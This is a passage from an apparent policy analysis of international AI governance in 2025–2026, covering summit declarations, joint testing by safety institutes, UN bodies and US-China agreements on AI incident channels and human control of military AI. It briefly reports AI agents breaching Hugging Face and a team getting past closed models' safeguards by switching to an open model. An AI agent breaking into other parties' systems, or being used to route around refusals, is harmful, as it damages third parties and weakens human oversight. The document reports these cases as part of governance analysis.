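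On the scale used here for national strategies, the Bletchley statement counts as a mention and the Seoul statement as a commitment. Ministers in Seoul planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Agreed thresholds could have become a common measure. The Paris statement noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits but contained no thresholds.

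The summit texts give mixed evidence on whether governments must choose between a precise text and a long list of signatories. China did not sign the Seoul statement, which is the most specific, but both the United States and China signed the Bletchley text, which named control. The hosts' priorities explain the change at least as well as such a trade-off does. Britain organised Bletchley as a safety summit, while India wanted to discuss development. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists economic growth, science, social empowerment and wider access to AI resources among the seven themes of the New Delhi declaration. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

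### Joint tests by safety institutes

Technical bodies have come closer than ministers to a common measure. In November 2024, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Members of the network had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. The first two dealt with language models and included tests in several languages. In the third, the institutes tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and skill at cyberattacks. The main purpose was to improve the tests by having several institutes run similar ones and compare what happened.

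None of the three exercises mainly tested whether people could stop an AI system. The institutes could test this in a later exercise without any government rewriting its strategy. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which suggests they see common measurement as its main job.

The United States stayed in the network after the White House adopted a strategy of dominance, which suggests that technical cooperation can survive a competitive strategy. But its partners in the network are mostly allies. China is not a member, so the two countries that build most frontier models do not take part in the same tests.

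### The United Nations

The UN includes both the United States and China, but the two AI processes its General Assembly decided to create in August 2025 have modest powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance are both limited to non-military uses. The panel's reports are to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so its 40 experts could recommend a sound way to measure shutdown times but could not require anyone to use it.

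The Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The meetings are for governments to exchange views and end with a summary from the co-chairs, but they have no power to set binding limits. The United States objected to the panel and voted against appointing its members in February 2026.

The Security Council took up the subject on 23 September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". This goal is stricter than those most governments have set, because "demonstrably" requires evidence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that governments first agree on small matters, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and finally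 create a global system of alerts.

Others at the meeting worried that safety rules would keep AI in a few hands. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to retain human control over AI but warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said his team had tried to use closed American models to defend the company against OpenAI's agents. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used an open Chinese model. Delangue considered the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger danger than its power.

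This disagreement matters for any common measure of control. A test that only a well-funded American company could afford to pass would look to Pakistan like a barrier to trade. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. If that group and the network of safety institutes each developed their own tests, they could produce two incompatible measures of control.

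### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026 and made limited progress on AI. They discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, officials held a dialogue on AI in New York as part of wider trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the dialogue candid and constructive. China's commerce ministry described it as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although Biden administration officials had discussed AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

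During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to continue their dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Neither account defines "incident" in its passages on the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

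If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, American officials might think they had to warn Beijing within an hour, after an investigation, or only if the break-in harmed patients. Without an agreed threshold, China could not tell whether a late warning was a breach or an honest disagreement. The number of alerts would also be a poor measure of control, because a country with better monitoring would send more of them.

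Before the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent set out a more useful plan. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared practices could lead to a shared measure, but each country could also learn from the other's methods and keep using its own.

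After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to involve humans in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and in the other, neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human. A drone strike on a single truck would fall under the first version but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

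The agreement is wider than the one Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would still be very hard to verify, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person ordered it. It also leaves out part of controllability, since an officer could approve an attack by a group of drones and then be unable to call them back.

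### Rivalry and the common interest

The pessimistic case starts with the United States and China. The American government seeks dominance, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. None of the agreements so far includes a common measure of control, so each government would have to take the other's word. Work on such measures can also easily lapse when a new host has other priorities, as happened with the thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul.

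The optimistic case is that no government wants AI it can't control, whatever its rank. This argument has some force even in the example. When being ahead is worth 2, racing is worthwhile only while each racer causes less than 3 in harm. If both governments came to believe that the harm was 3.5, a lone racer would get 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by going slowly. The agent incidents of 2026 may have raised both governments' estimates of the harm. The May meeting ended with nothing signed, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in the summer, and the two countries agreed on the incident channel in September. That timing fits the explanation but isn't proof, since trade talks were also improving.

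But states can share an interest in controlling AI without sharing an interest in going slowly. A state can want to control its own AI so that it can use more of it, as the White House does when it justifies control research by its value to the armed forces. Better control would make each system less risky, but it could also remove a reason for caution and let both states race faster.

The common interest is therefore strongest where cooperation barely affects a country's rank. Warning a rival about a runaway agent gives up almost no advantage and may prevent a crisis. Sharing a method for testing shutdowns gives up slightly more, because it can reveal how a country's own developers work. An agreement to slow development would require each government to give up the goal at the centre of its strategy, which would be reasonable only with reliable verification. The record fits this order, as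 governments have agreed on alerts, have started to discuss test methods and have made no agreement to slow down.

This evidence better supports the pessimistic reading for limits on AI development and the optimistic reading for warnings and testing. Common tests might eventually make limits more realistic by giving governments better evidence of the size of the risk and a way to check each other's promises. Amodei's sequence relies on the same idea, but it could stall at the first stage, as governments may be content with a channel that lets them show concern without accepting inspections.

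### Do strategies predict diplomacy?

The US AI Action Plan is only a partial guide to the administration's behavior. Someone who had read it could have predicted the chip restrictions and Trump's statement to the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. They probably would not have predicted that the Treasury secretary would propose a system of AI alerts to China that same week. Roytburg treats this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy don't fully match.

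The administration had already been inconsistent about summits. It refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, published a strategy for AI dominance that July, and endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, while its officials at the summit rejected global governance of AI. It most likely endorsed the declaration because its principles were voluntary and included little that the White House opposed. A signature on a summit statement is therefore weak evidence that a government has changed its mind.

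A reader of China's strategies would have underestimated its willingness to support AI safety publicly. The strategies at most mention keeping AI controllable, yet China signed the Bletchley statement, and Xi said at the White House in September that AI should always be "under human control". The strategies were a better guide to China's interest in organising other countries, since "AI Plus" included a passage on global governance and the new cooperation organisation followed a year later. Xi's words also served a diplomatic purpose, because they echoed the language of the Security Council debate and made China look like the more responsible power without burdening its developers.

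Britain diverged from its strategy in the other direction. It took the risk from misaligned AGI seriously in its 2021 strategy and hosted the first safety summit two years later. But in February 2025, a month after publishing a plan centred on growth, it refused to sign the Paris statement. This was not necessarily a retreat from safety, since the government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

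These are only three countries, and their leaders had more reason than most to improvise, because frontier companies or major summits had made AI an urgent diplomatic subject for them. A published strategy may be a better predictor for a government that seldom negotiates on AI. The three strategies were most reliable on goals that mattered to the countries' economies and armed forces, and much less reliable on safety talks, which depended on recent incidents, who was hosting and the drawbacks of signing. A government whose strategy lacks a measure of control might therefore still accept one in an international agreement, but its negotiators would arrive without a figure of their own to offer.
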